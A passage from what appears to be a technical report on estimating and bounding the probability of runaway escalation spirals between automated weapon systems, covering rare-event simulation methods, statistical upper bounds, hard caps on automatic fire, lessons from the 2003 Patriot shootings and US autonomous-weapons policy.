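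The main obstacle to using this method for escalation is that it needs labelled failures, and a team that has never seen a spiral has none. The team could produce some by making both policies more aggressive, but it would then be fitting the learned measure to the spirals of those policies rather than the original ones. Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true probability, but this guarantee doesn't protect against an estimate that is too low.

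### What 10,000 games would cost

A small network can choose an action in a fraction of a second, so the physical simulation usually limits how many runs a team can do. With language models, the decisions are the main cost. The table assumes games of 15 turns, 1,600 tokens written and 10,000 read for each decision, and prices of $10 per million tokens written and $2 per million read. Real prices vary widely between models.

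| | One game | 10,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by both sides | 30 | 300,000 |
| Tokens written | 48,000 | 480 million |
| Tokens read | 300,000 | 3 billion |
| Cost of writing | $0.48 | $4,800 |
| Cost of reading | $0.60 | $6,000 |
| Total cost | $1.08 | $10,800 |

At 50 tokens a second, a game would take 16 minutes, and a team running 100 games at once would finish all 10,000 in a little over a day. Those games are affordable, but the 100 million that naive Monte Carlo needs for a one-in-a-million event would cost $108 million. Importance sampling would cost about $6,000 if it needed only 5,500 games, as it did with the best proposal in the return-fire model. It is unclear whether anyone can find a comparably good proposal for language models.

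### Fixed models with random inputs

In early work on learned agents, failures were scarce, so Uesato and colleagues (2018) used weaker versions of an agent, which fail more often, to predict which situations were dangerous for the finished one. They then tested the finished agent mostly in those situations and used importance weights to correct for the oversampling. This speeds up testing only if the finished agent fails in much the same situations as the weaker versions.

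Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to challenge a self-driving car, using only the moments that mattered for safety. They reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. Their method changes the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, which has no equivalent in a contest between two fixed policies.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often very small models, given random strings of tokens at temperature zero, would output a chosen token next. They used 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

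"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling, which favours input tokens that raise the target token's score, with a method that doesn't search for inputs that produce the target. The second method records the network's activations on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which can turn 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token, and it is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

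Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate. But before scoring each method, they adjusted its results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a team testing a real system wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, because it had found no input that produced them. The pairing method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

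Parulekar and Liu also tried splitting on the network's internal numbers. This method's estimates were the closest to the truth on average, but the errors varied more from one token to the next, and a few estimates were far too low. The method draws from a distribution fitted to the internal numbers instead of from real inputs, and the fit can be poor in the extremes. The pairing method is better if underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they arguably are for a flash war.

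For some policies, it is also much easier to estimate the probability of an output than to find an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that its input can't be recovered from its output. No search could find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can calculate that output's probability by treating the hash as random. Importance sampling might fail in the same way on a weapon policy with an obscure trigger, although the policy's probability of firing would probably be much harder to estimate than the probability of a hash output.

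### Reweighting a model's own words

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the input fixed and estimate how likely the model's own random draws are to produce a rare event. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the language model, trained to make the event more likely using a signal such as the probability of the target word at each step. A penalty keeps the copy's probabilities close to the original model's, and it grows stronger when the importance weights become too unequal. After training the copy on 38,400 texts, they freeze it, draw new texts from it, and weight each one to correct for the difference between the copy and the original model.

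The two models tested were very small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The table gives results for the smaller model. The target in every row is that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true probability.

| Event | Probability | Naive samples | Weighted samples | Saving in computing time, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given word within 50 tokens (ten words tested) | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,100 | 950-fold |
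| "the", "was", "connect" in that order within 10 tokens | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same three words in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in that order within 10 tokens | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | none (about 60 times slower) |

The results for three words are more relevant to escalation, since a spiral also needs several things to happen in one run. The saving was smaller when the words could come in any order, because the copy had to cover every order.

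Like the cross-entropy method, this method fails when the copy learns only some of the ways an event can happen, and a high effective sample size doesn't rule that out. Other methods did worse in this comparison. Versions of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable saving on the 50-token texts. A method by Dorman and colleagues, which makes repeated small changes to existing texts, produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

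Yang and colleagues could check their estimates at such low probabilities because they didn't have to wait for the rare word to appear. In ordinary texts, they added up its probability at each step until it first appeared, so every text contributed to the reference value. An analyst could similarly record a model's probability of ordering a strike at each decision. For a chain of 50 engagements, though, this avoids waiting only for the last one, and the first 49 still have to happen in the simulation. Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty with their three-word events, where the earlier words had to appear first.

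A game of 48,000 tokens is also nearly a thousand times as long as their longest texts. If the analyst alters both models, the weight of a game is the product of the two sides' weights. If each side's noise alone would multiply the number of games needed by ten, and the two are independent, together they multiply it by 100. Splitting therefore looks more promising for full games, perhaps with an altered model for the opening decision only.

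### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A team that can't reach the rare event could instead measure how the risk grows among more common cases and extend the trend. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for a model that will receive far more queries in use than in testing. For each test query they estimate the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

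ln(share of queries that score at least ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Suppose the elicitation probability *p* is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 100,000 for the worst in 1,000. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by 5/6. The forecast is about one in 15,000 for the worst query in 10,000, and one in 3,000 for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 harmful requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries.

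To apply this to escalation, the analyst would treat each opening situation as a query and estimate the chance that it leads to a spiral. Measuring that chance takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues could mostly read the probability of a specific answer directly from the model, but the probability of a spiral can't be read that way. They suggest importance sampling as a way to get elicitation probabilities with less computation, so extrapolation would add to the rare-event methods rather than replace them.

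The straight line also holds only if the worst cases in the test set are the same kind as the worst cases in use. If jamming affects one situation in 1,000, a test set of 100 situations has a 90% chance of containing no jamming. The ten highest scores would then all come from normal encounters, so the line would not account for the effect of jamming.

### When both sides make the same mistake

The return-fire model assumes that each side's replies are independent of the other's, given the shots fired. This assumption may fail when both forces use the same learned model, or models trained on similar data. Suppose each side's learned model misreads a certain kind of radar picture as an attack in one encounter out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, both sides misread the same encounter one time in a million. If both sides run the same model and see the same picture, both misread it one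 time in 1,000.

The effect on spirals is smaller but still large. Suppose a misreading raises a side's mean number of replies from 0.5 to 0.9 for the rest of the encounter. Identical errors then produce about 44 spirals per million encounters, the same as jamming did, while unrelated errors produce only about two. Engineers testing each side's model separately would measure the same error rate in both cases, so they couldn't detect the difference.

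An analyst with access to both models can easily measure how much their errors overlap by collecting inputs that one model misreads and showing them to the other. The simulation also has to include the shared causes of error. If a single jammer would affect both A's and B's sensors, drawing their errors independently leaves out that shared cause. Similarity between the models doesn't necessarily make escalation more likely, because two copies of a cautious model will both tend to be cautious, as two copies of GPT-5.2 were in one of the games in *AI Arms and Influence*.

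Shared errors differ from feedback, in which each system reacts to what the others have done. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues isolated feedback among copies of the same model. They had 13 language models recommend songs, with each model playing thousands of agents with different invented personalities. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In one "world" per model, the agents could not see each other's choices. In eight others, they saw how many recommendations each song already had, and in another eight, the titles were also listed in order of popularity.

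The results were stable without the counts, but with them the same model produced different hits in different worlds, depending on early choices. For all 13 models, when the list was in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did. More capable models herded less. In an earlier experiment with human listeners, people's later choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. The models showed no consistent correction of this kind. Hashemi and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled comparison, because the people heard music and the models read lyrics.

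Unlike forces in combat, the song-recommending agents had no opponent, no deadline and nothing to lose, and they imitated each other instead of retaliating. Their activity also could not run away in the sense used here, because each agent could make at most four recommendations whatever the others did. Feedback only changed which songs they recommended. The nearest military equivalent is a group of batteries on the same side that treat each other's fire as evidence of an attack. To model this, the offspring matrix would need positive entries for fire provoked by a side's own fire, where the return-fire model has zeros.

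The design would be useful for testing weapons, though. An analyst could run the same encounters twice, once with each battery able to see the others' engagements and once without. If several batteries make mistakes together when they can't see each other's engagements, those mistakes come from a shared cause, such as the same software or the same false track. Any additional fire when they can see each other's engagements comes from feedback.

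## What upper bound can be put on the probability of a spiral?

An upper bound on the probability of a spiral, *p*, should be above the true value with a stated confidence, but it doesn't have to be close to it, as an estimate should. Ordinary simulation gives an upper bound without any assumptions about the two policies, but showing that *p* is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a spiral. Getting a bound with less computation requires an assumption about how both forces behave, or a device that limits how often they can fire.

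### What clean runs can prove

A batch of *n* runs is clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, because any larger value would produce a clean batch even less often:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A team with 10,000 clean runs can therefore claim a probability below 3 in 10,000. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the general formula. Ruling out a probability of α or more, with a chance δ of being wrong, takes ln δ/ln(1 − α) clean runs. For one in a million and 5%, that is 2,995,731 runs. (The intervals for the language-model games had 2.5% at each end, which makes their upper limit for a clean batch about 3.7/*n*.)

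Policies with a true spiral probability below one in a million often fail a test that requires three million runs without a spiral. In the return-fire model, the true probability is 7.3 in 10 million, but only 11% of batches of three million runs would contain no spirals. A pair of policies would need a true probability of about one in 58 million to pass 95% of the time.

If the batch contains *k* spirals, the exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value of *p* that makes *k* or fewer spirals 5% likely:

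Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*) = 0.05, summed over *j* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* runs out of *n*.

| Spirals in the batch | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to show *p* is below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 17/*n* | 17 million |
| 100 | 118/*n* | 118 million |

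Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, compare the exact interval with the textbook one, which adds a multiple of the estimated standard deviation to the estimate. The exact interval is a little too wide but always valid, while the textbook interval can fail when events are rare. For example, if a batch contains three spirals on average, the textbook 95% upper bound is below the true probability about 20% of the time.

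The team also has to choose *n* in advance. Suppose it plans three million runs, but extends the batch to 4.7 million if one spiral appears and to 6.3 million if a second does. A pair with a true probability of exactly one in a million would then pass 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. Bai and Lam give a separate exact interval for teams that keep running simulations until they have seen a fixed number of events.

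### Why an error bar is not enough

The usual error bar around an importance-sampling or splitting estimate isn't a safe upper bound, because it reflects only the runs that occurred. In the jamming example, a typical batch that misses the jammed spirals gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.85 in a million, but the true probability is 44 in a million.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that such an error can stay hidden with high probability, and demonstrates this on a two-dimensional problem with two routes to failure. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave about half the true probability, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Estimates from adaptive multilevel splitting were 30% to 40% too low.

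Even without a missed route, a few large weights can make the interval too narrow. In one experiment in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 86% of the time. *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling* (2010) offers a correction that keeps that rate at 95% or more, but the correction is for fitting statistical models and doesn't directly apply to a failure probability.

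These estimates support a lower bound. If an estimate is never negative and its average is no higher than the true probability, it can exceed 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. An estimate of one in a million therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that *p* is at least one in 20 million. The guarantee from Wang and colleagues also supports a lower bound, so it can help show that a pair of policies is dangerous.

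### A guarantee for weighted runs

In April 2026, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, published an upper bound for importance sampling that holds for any number of runs. They draw a share α of the runs from a distribution that favours failures and the rest from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed *W* = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true probability is at most

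mean score + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β)/(3(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of runs and *V* is the sample variance of the scores. The analyst needs to know nothing about the two policies except how to run them, although the program must be able to calculate the probability of each input under both distributions. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula. More inputs make it harder to learn where failures occur, which makes the bound looser but not invalid.

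The method worked well for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) that left its permitted height range in about 1.37% of runs. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, it gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from counting.

The last term is too large for very rare events. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6*W*/*N*, even if no run fails. If half the runs come from each distribution, *W* is 2, and showing that *p* is below one in a million takes at least 17 million runs. That is nearly six times as many as ordinary simulation needs when no run fails.

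A better formula could help only a little. Suppose the favoured distribution never produces one particular route to a spiral. Then only the ordinary half of the runs could contain it, and the chance that none of them does is above 5% unless the route's probability is at least about 6/*N*. A method that assumes nothing about where spirals come from can't rule out such a route, so it can't justify a bound below about 6/*N*, which is higher than the 3/*N* from clean ordinary runs.

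### Learning a set that contains every failure

Arief and colleagues get below this limit by assuming that if one set of inputs leads to failure, any set at least as extreme in every respect does too. This is true in the return-fire model, because adding replies never shortens a chain.

Under this assumption, if a run is safe, every milder combination of inputs is also safe. For example, if a three-second false track and a 40-second delay by the supervisor didn't cause a spiral, a shorter track with a shorter delay wouldn't either. The inputs that safe runs haven't yet ruled out form an outer set, which contains every failure. The probability of this set is therefore an upper bound on *p*.

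The outer set has a jagged boundary, which makes importance sampling inefficient. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, then move it until the network labels as safe only points that the runs have proved safe. They estimate the probability of the enlarged set using a mixture of normal distributions centred on the most likely failure in each part of the set. That estimate still has a sampling error, but the search for these centres covers the whole enlarged set.

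In their two-dimensional test, the bounds always contained the true probability, even when it was around 4 in 10²⁴. Their second test was a self-driving car following a human driver whose acceleration changed at random 15 times. They report that about 1,000 runs, taking 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, while naive Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months. But the true crash rate is unknown, and they say only that this test is close to meeting their assumption.

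For two forces, the assumption has to hold for both policies acting together. A policy that fires at a track moving at Mach 3 but dismisses one at Mach 30 as a sensor fault breaks it, because the more extreme reading is safer. A learned policy may also break it by firing on small, isolated regions of inputs. If the assumption fails, the outer set could leave out real spirals, and the bound could be too low.

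The bound also loosens quickly as the number of inputs grows. A safe run that is exactly average in every input rules out a quarter of the cases with two inputs, but only one in 32,768 with 15. Arief and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned set can extend beyond the true one. One term in that limit shrinks roughly as *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of runs and *d* is the number of inputs. Halving that term takes about four times as many runs with two inputs and about 33,000 times as many with 15.

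### Certificates

A certificate replaces sampling with a proof. The analyst looks for a function *V* that gives every state of the simulation a number. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, list four conditions, which for a spiral become:

1. *V* is never negative.
2. *V* is at most 1 at the start of a run.
3. *V* is at least 1/ε in every state that counts as a spiral.
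4. From any state with *V* up to 1/ε, the average value of *V* after the next step is no higher than its present value.

If all four hold, the probability of a spiral is at most ε. The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with one dollar, can't borrow and plays only fair or losing games. The gambler's chance of ever holding a million dollars is at most one in a million, because otherwise the gambler's holdings would average more than one dollar. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, and engineers call this kind of *V* a stochastic barrier function.

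Checking the fourth condition requires knowing how the simulation moves from each state to the next, including what both policies do. An analyst who doesn't know B's policy could use what Mallik and Žikelić call the "demonic" version, which covers every choice B could make within a stated range. That range has to be narrow, because if B can fire 50 times whatever A does, no certificate can rule out 50 engagements.

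Existing tools are far from handling two armed forces. Mallik and Žikelić tested theirs on one-dimensional random walks, guaranteeing safety with a probability of at least 10%, and some searches still ran out of time after 15 minutes. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) trains a neural network to serve as the certificate and verifies probabilities as high as 99.9999%, a failure risk of one in a million. It divides the possible states into a grid and checks every cell. In one example, taking logarithms allowed cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension. But the positions and velocities of two drones are 12 variables, and dividing each into 100 intervals would make 10²⁴ cells. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an "acute need" for methods that scale better.

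A certificate also applies to only one system and one policy. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to reuse part of a guarantee after the system changes.

Some researchers use samples instead of a known model, which brings back the cost of sampling. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) requires at least

*N* = (2/(α₁α₂)) × (ln(1/δ) + *m* + 1)

samples, where *m* is the number of adjustable coefficients in the certificate. With confidence 1 − δ, the system then has a chance of at least 1 − α₂ of staying safe for one step, from all but a share α₁ of states. A quadratic certificate has six coefficients for two state variables and 231 for 20. If both α₁ and α₂ are one in 1,000, the formula gives about 20 million samples for two variables and 470 million for 20, at 95% confidence.

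That guarantee covers a single step. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) distinguishes guarantees for one given state from those that hold for all states at once. A chain of replies needs a guarantee for all states, because nobody knows which ones it will pass through. The risk also adds up over time. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), if each step meets its condition with probability 1 − ε, the guarantee for *k* steps is (1 − ε)^*k*. A ten-minute exchange simulated in one-second steps has 600 steps, so keeping the total risk below one in a million requires ε to be below about 1.7 in a billion.

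### A bound from the number of replies

A simple model allows a bound by hand. Suppose that in every state, whatever has happened so far, an engagement provokes at most *m* replies on average, and *m* is below one. The average sizes of the rounds then shrink as they do in the return-fire model, so the average length of the whole chain is at most

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

Markov's inequality turns this average into a bound. If a share *q* of chains reached 50 engagements, those chains alone would contribute at least 50*q* to the average, so *q* can't exceed 1/(50(1 − *m*)). For *m* = 0.5, the bound is 4%, about 55,000 times the true probability in the return-fire model.

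The bound is so loose partly because the average number of replies doesn't show whether they come singly or in salvos. A policy that ignores 97 engagements out of 98 and answers the other with 49 shots also averages half a reply per engagement. If both sides used it, 1% of runs would reach 50 engagements, so no bound that uses only the mean can be below 1%.

Knowing more about the distribution of replies gives a much better bound. Let *K* be the number of replies to one engagement.

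| Assumption about the replies | Bound on the chance of 50 engagements |
|---|---|
| Mean at most 0.5 in every state | 4% |
| Independent, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 | 0.17% |
| Average of 2^*K* at most 1.65 in every state | 1 in 12,900 |
| Independent and Poisson with mean 0.5 | 1 in 117,000 |

The third row comes from a certificate that fits on one line. Let *i* be the number of engagements whose replies the program has already drawn and *u* the number still unanswered, and set

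*V* = 2^(*u* − 1) × 1.213^*i*

*V* starts at 1, since *i* is 0 and *u* is 1. Each draw multiplies *V* by 2^(*K* − 1) × 1.213. For a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, the average of 2^*K* is e^0.5, or 1.65, so the average factor is 1.65/2 × 1.213, which is 1. *V* therefore does not rise on average, but in any run that reaches the 50th engagement it is at least 1.213⁴⁹, or about 12,900, by then.

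The last row uses the fact that a chain can reach 50 engagements only if the first 49 provoke at least 49 replies. The number of those replies is Poisson with mean 24.5, and the chance that it reaches 49 is 8.5 in a million.

The tighter bounds fail if their assumptions are wrong. In the earlier example of ten batteries that always react together, the mean is still 0.5, but the average of 2^*K* is 52. The true probability of a spiral is about one in 250, which is well above the bound in the third row but below the 4% bound from the mean alone.

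Even the 4% bound requires both sides to average at most half a reply per engagement in every state, and a simulation can measure this average only in the states it visits. If jamming raised the average to 0.9, the bound would rise to 20%. If A averages *a* replies and B averages *b*, with *ab* below one, a chain that A starts has at most (1 + *b*)/(1 − *ab*) engagements on average. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.4, the bound on the probability of a spiral is 14%.

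### Capping automatic fire

A force can also set a hard limit on its own automatic fire. Suppose a counter in A's launchers blocks automatic fire after 24 engagements, whatever A's policy has learned, until an officer lifts the block. If B has the same cap, the two sides together can't exceed 48 automatic engagements, and establishing this limit requires no analysis of either policy. If only A has the cap, B can still answer A's last shots with a large salvo. But if each engagement provokes at most one reply, the two sides take turns, and A's cap alone keeps the chain below 50.

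The counter has to be separate from the policy, so a software update or a faulty network can't change it. It also has to cover the whole force, because ten batteries with separate caps of five can fire 50 times in total. A shared count depends on communications, which jamming can cut, so the designers must decide whether a battery that loses contact stops firing or continues.

A spiral can then happen only if an exchange reaches the cap and the cap fails. The cap is much easier to test than a whole spiral, because engineers can make the policy demand another shot in every test. Suppose the cap takes effect at the tenth engagement. In the return-fire model, 1.4% of runs get that far. Even if every exchange that got past a failed cap became a spiral, a failure rate below one in 14,000 would keep *p* below one in a million. About 42,000 tests without a cap failure would show such a rate with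 95% confidence. Showing the same bound on *p* with the full simulation would take about three million runs without a spiral.

Tests of the cap have to reproduce the conditions in which an exchange would reach it. A cap that never fails in the laboratory might fail often under the same jamming that started the exchange. In the worst case, it would fail every time an exchange reached it.

A cap restrains only the force that adopts it, unlike a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which stops every trader at once, and it can seriously weaken that force's defence. In the earlier example of a raid by 200 drones, a defender with a cap of 24 would cease automatic fire with 176 drones still on their way. If one drone arrived every second and an officer took two minutes to lift the cap, 120 of them would meet no automatic fire. An enemy who knew about the cap could use it up first by sending 24 cheap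 decoys.

The defender could exempt shots at incoming missiles and cap only strikes on launchers and crewed aircraft. This would keep weapons like the Phalanx gun useful and limit the strikes that sustain most chains. But a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy jet in 2003 after mistaking it for a missile, so the exemption would still allow the kind of mistake that starts an exchange. If a jammer kept producing false missile tracks, exempt batteries could continue firing at them without limit.

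The value of a cap depends on how likely a large raid is. With 10,000 encounters a year, the return-fire model gives a 0.7% annual chance of a spiral. If a raid big enough to exceed the cap is more likely than that, the cap will weaken a real defence more often than it prevents a spiral. The cap could still be worthwhile, because a spiral might start a war that neither side wanted, while a raid of that size probably means a war has already begun. A cap on either side benefits both, but it weakens only the side that adopts it in a raid. Two governments might therefore accept caps together that neither would accept alone, if each could check that the other's counter was real and still switched on.

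## How far does a simulated probability apply to real forces?

A simulated probability applies to real forces only as far as the simulator, the scenario distribution and the modelled opponent resemble their real counterparts. In the return-fire model, a modest error in one input can change the probability of a spiral by a factor of several hundred, and extra runs would not reveal the error. Simulated probabilities are therefore more useful for judging which of two designs is more dangerous than for judging how dangerous either one is.

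### Small errors in the number of replies

Suppose the analyst believes that each engagement provokes 0.5 replies on average, but the true mean is 0.4 or 0.6. The exact formula for chain sizes gives very different probabilities for these three means.

| Mean replies | 10 or more engagements | 50 or more engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.37% | 1 in 760 million |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 1 in 1.4 million |
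| 0.6 | 3.5% | 1 in 17,000 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the probability of at least ten engagements rises by a factor of nine, and the probability of at least 50 by a factor of about 44,000. An error in the mean compounds with each reply, and a chain of 50 engagements needs 49 replies. When the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of a chain of exactly 50 rises by a factor of 1.2⁴⁹ × e⁻⁵, or about 51. The probabilities of longer chains rise by even more, so the probability of at least 50 engagements rises by a factor of 79.

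A sampling error of 10% puts the estimate between about 6.5 and 8.0 in 10 million. An error of only 0.002 in the mean number of replies shifts the estimate by as much, so reducing the sampling error helps little until the analyst knows the mean to about three decimal places.

Measuring a mean of 0.5 replies per engagement to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 190 engagements. Matching a 10% sampling error takes about 136,000. A simulator can produce that many quickly, but they only show how often the simulated forces reply. No public record appears to contain even 190 engagements between two automated forces in a real crisis.

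Errors in the scenario distribution usually do less harm, because they don't compound. In the earlier jamming example, if jamming affected one encounter in 100 instead of one in 1,000, there would be about 430 spirals per million encounters instead of 44. A tenfold error in the input therefore produces about a tenfold error in the result. Leaving jamming out altogether would make the estimate 60 times too low.

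### The parts of the model that only long chains use

Checking the simulator against short exchanges, which are common, does not show that it is accurate for long ones. Suppose both sides behave exactly as modelled for the first nine engagements, but from the tenth onwards each engagement provokes 0.9 replies on average instead of 0.5. The probability of reaching ten engagements is still 1.4%, and every shorter chain is just as likely as before. The probability of reaching 50 rises to about one in 600, roughly 2,300 times the original figure.

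More than 98% of runs end before the change has any effect, so even a thorough comparison of short exchanges would miss it. Real forces could easily change late in an exchange too. By the tenth engagement, some radars may be damaged, some batteries may have lost contact with headquarters, and a learned policy may be receiving inputs unlike anything in its training.

Automation is also least dependable in these conditions. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based systems often perform poorly in novel situations, because they can only follow the rules they have, and that an adversary can feed a neural network false data that it will misidentify with high confidence. They also warn of automation bias, in which people in a crisis defer to the machine instead of using their own judgement. A simulated supervisor whose reaction times come from calm training sessions could therefore stop chains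 that a real one would let continue.

### An opponent whose policy is secret

A's engineers can run their own policy in the simulator, but they have to guess B's, so a range of probabilities across a stated set of opponents is more honest than a single number. The table assumes that A fires first and averages 0.5 replies, and that B has one of three policies.

| B's mean replies | Chance of 50 engagements |
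|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 34 billion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1.0 | 1 in 520 |

The analyst should report all three probabilities. Averaging them with equal weights gives about one in 1,600, but nearly all of that comes from the most aggressive opponent, and the weights are a guess.

The largest value is an upper bound only for the policies in the set. If B averages 2.5 replies, 27% of chains never end. In this model a spiral always becomes more likely as B's mean rises, so one in 520 is also an upper bound for every mean below 1.0. A learned policy has no single number like this, and testing three networks guarantees nothing about a fourth, even one that seems to lie between them.

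A set of opponents also goes out of date. Leys argues that experience will not reduce the uncertainty created by rival autonomous weapons, because both sides keep replacing their systems and lessons from two older systems may not apply to their successors. He also thinks some unpredictability is inevitable, since a perfectly predictable weapon would be vulnerable to a more adaptable one. The set should therefore include policies trained to provoke A's policy, as well as the analyst's best guess at what B has now.

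### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A weapon can meet conditions that its designers and testers didn't allow for, as happened during the invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet.

A British board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery also received no reply when it checked electronically whether the aircraft was friendly. The crew had trained mainly to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms.

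The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, found that the Patriot missile system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced few missiles and thousands of friendly flights. Leys sees a trade-off, because an automatic response that protects troops from a fast missile can also hit friendly forces.

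The board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had worked poorly. This problem had already appeared in training exercises, so an analyst could have included it in a simulation. A simulation that used the equipment's intended reliability would have underestimated the risk, however many times it was run. The interference that probably produced the false missile before the Navy jet was lost is harder to anticipate, because testing one battery alone can't reveal interference from neighbouring batteries.

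These cases are evidence about the first shots in an escalation. All the forces involved were on the same side, so the cases don't show how an adversary's automated weapons would have responded.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries", including analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, which could include an escalation spiral. Changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing require new tests, with modelling and simulation "whenever feasible". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need.

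The directive fits escalation spirals poorly in three ways. First, it defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. In the exchange over the strait, B's commanders intended their drones to strike the launchers, so a chain of 50 engagements might contain only one unintended engagement, the first. Second, the directive exempts from senior review operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at equipment, such as incoming missiles and drones, rather than at people. These weapons are the most likely to fire automatically, though the testing rules still apply to them. Third, the directive does not cover cyber weapons, which can respond to each other fastest.

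The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no numerical values for these levels or thresholds. It also relies on Military Standard 882E, a general safety standard that gives example probability bands, such as less than one in a million for an "improbable" mishap. However, the standard states that the failure probability of a software function is difficult to determine and can't be based on historical data.

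A new version may already exist. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gave January 2023 as the latest update, which rules out a revision in 2025. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by early September, but no reliable public report confirms that the Pentagon issued it. The memorandum also requires an annual review. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had objected to a rushed revision and asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text sped up fielding or shortened testing.

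It is unclear whether any US ally sets a numerical limit, and an international one looks unlikely for now. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying a Washington Post report, US and Russian negotiators had the requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a draft of UN rules.

### Is a doubtful number better than none?

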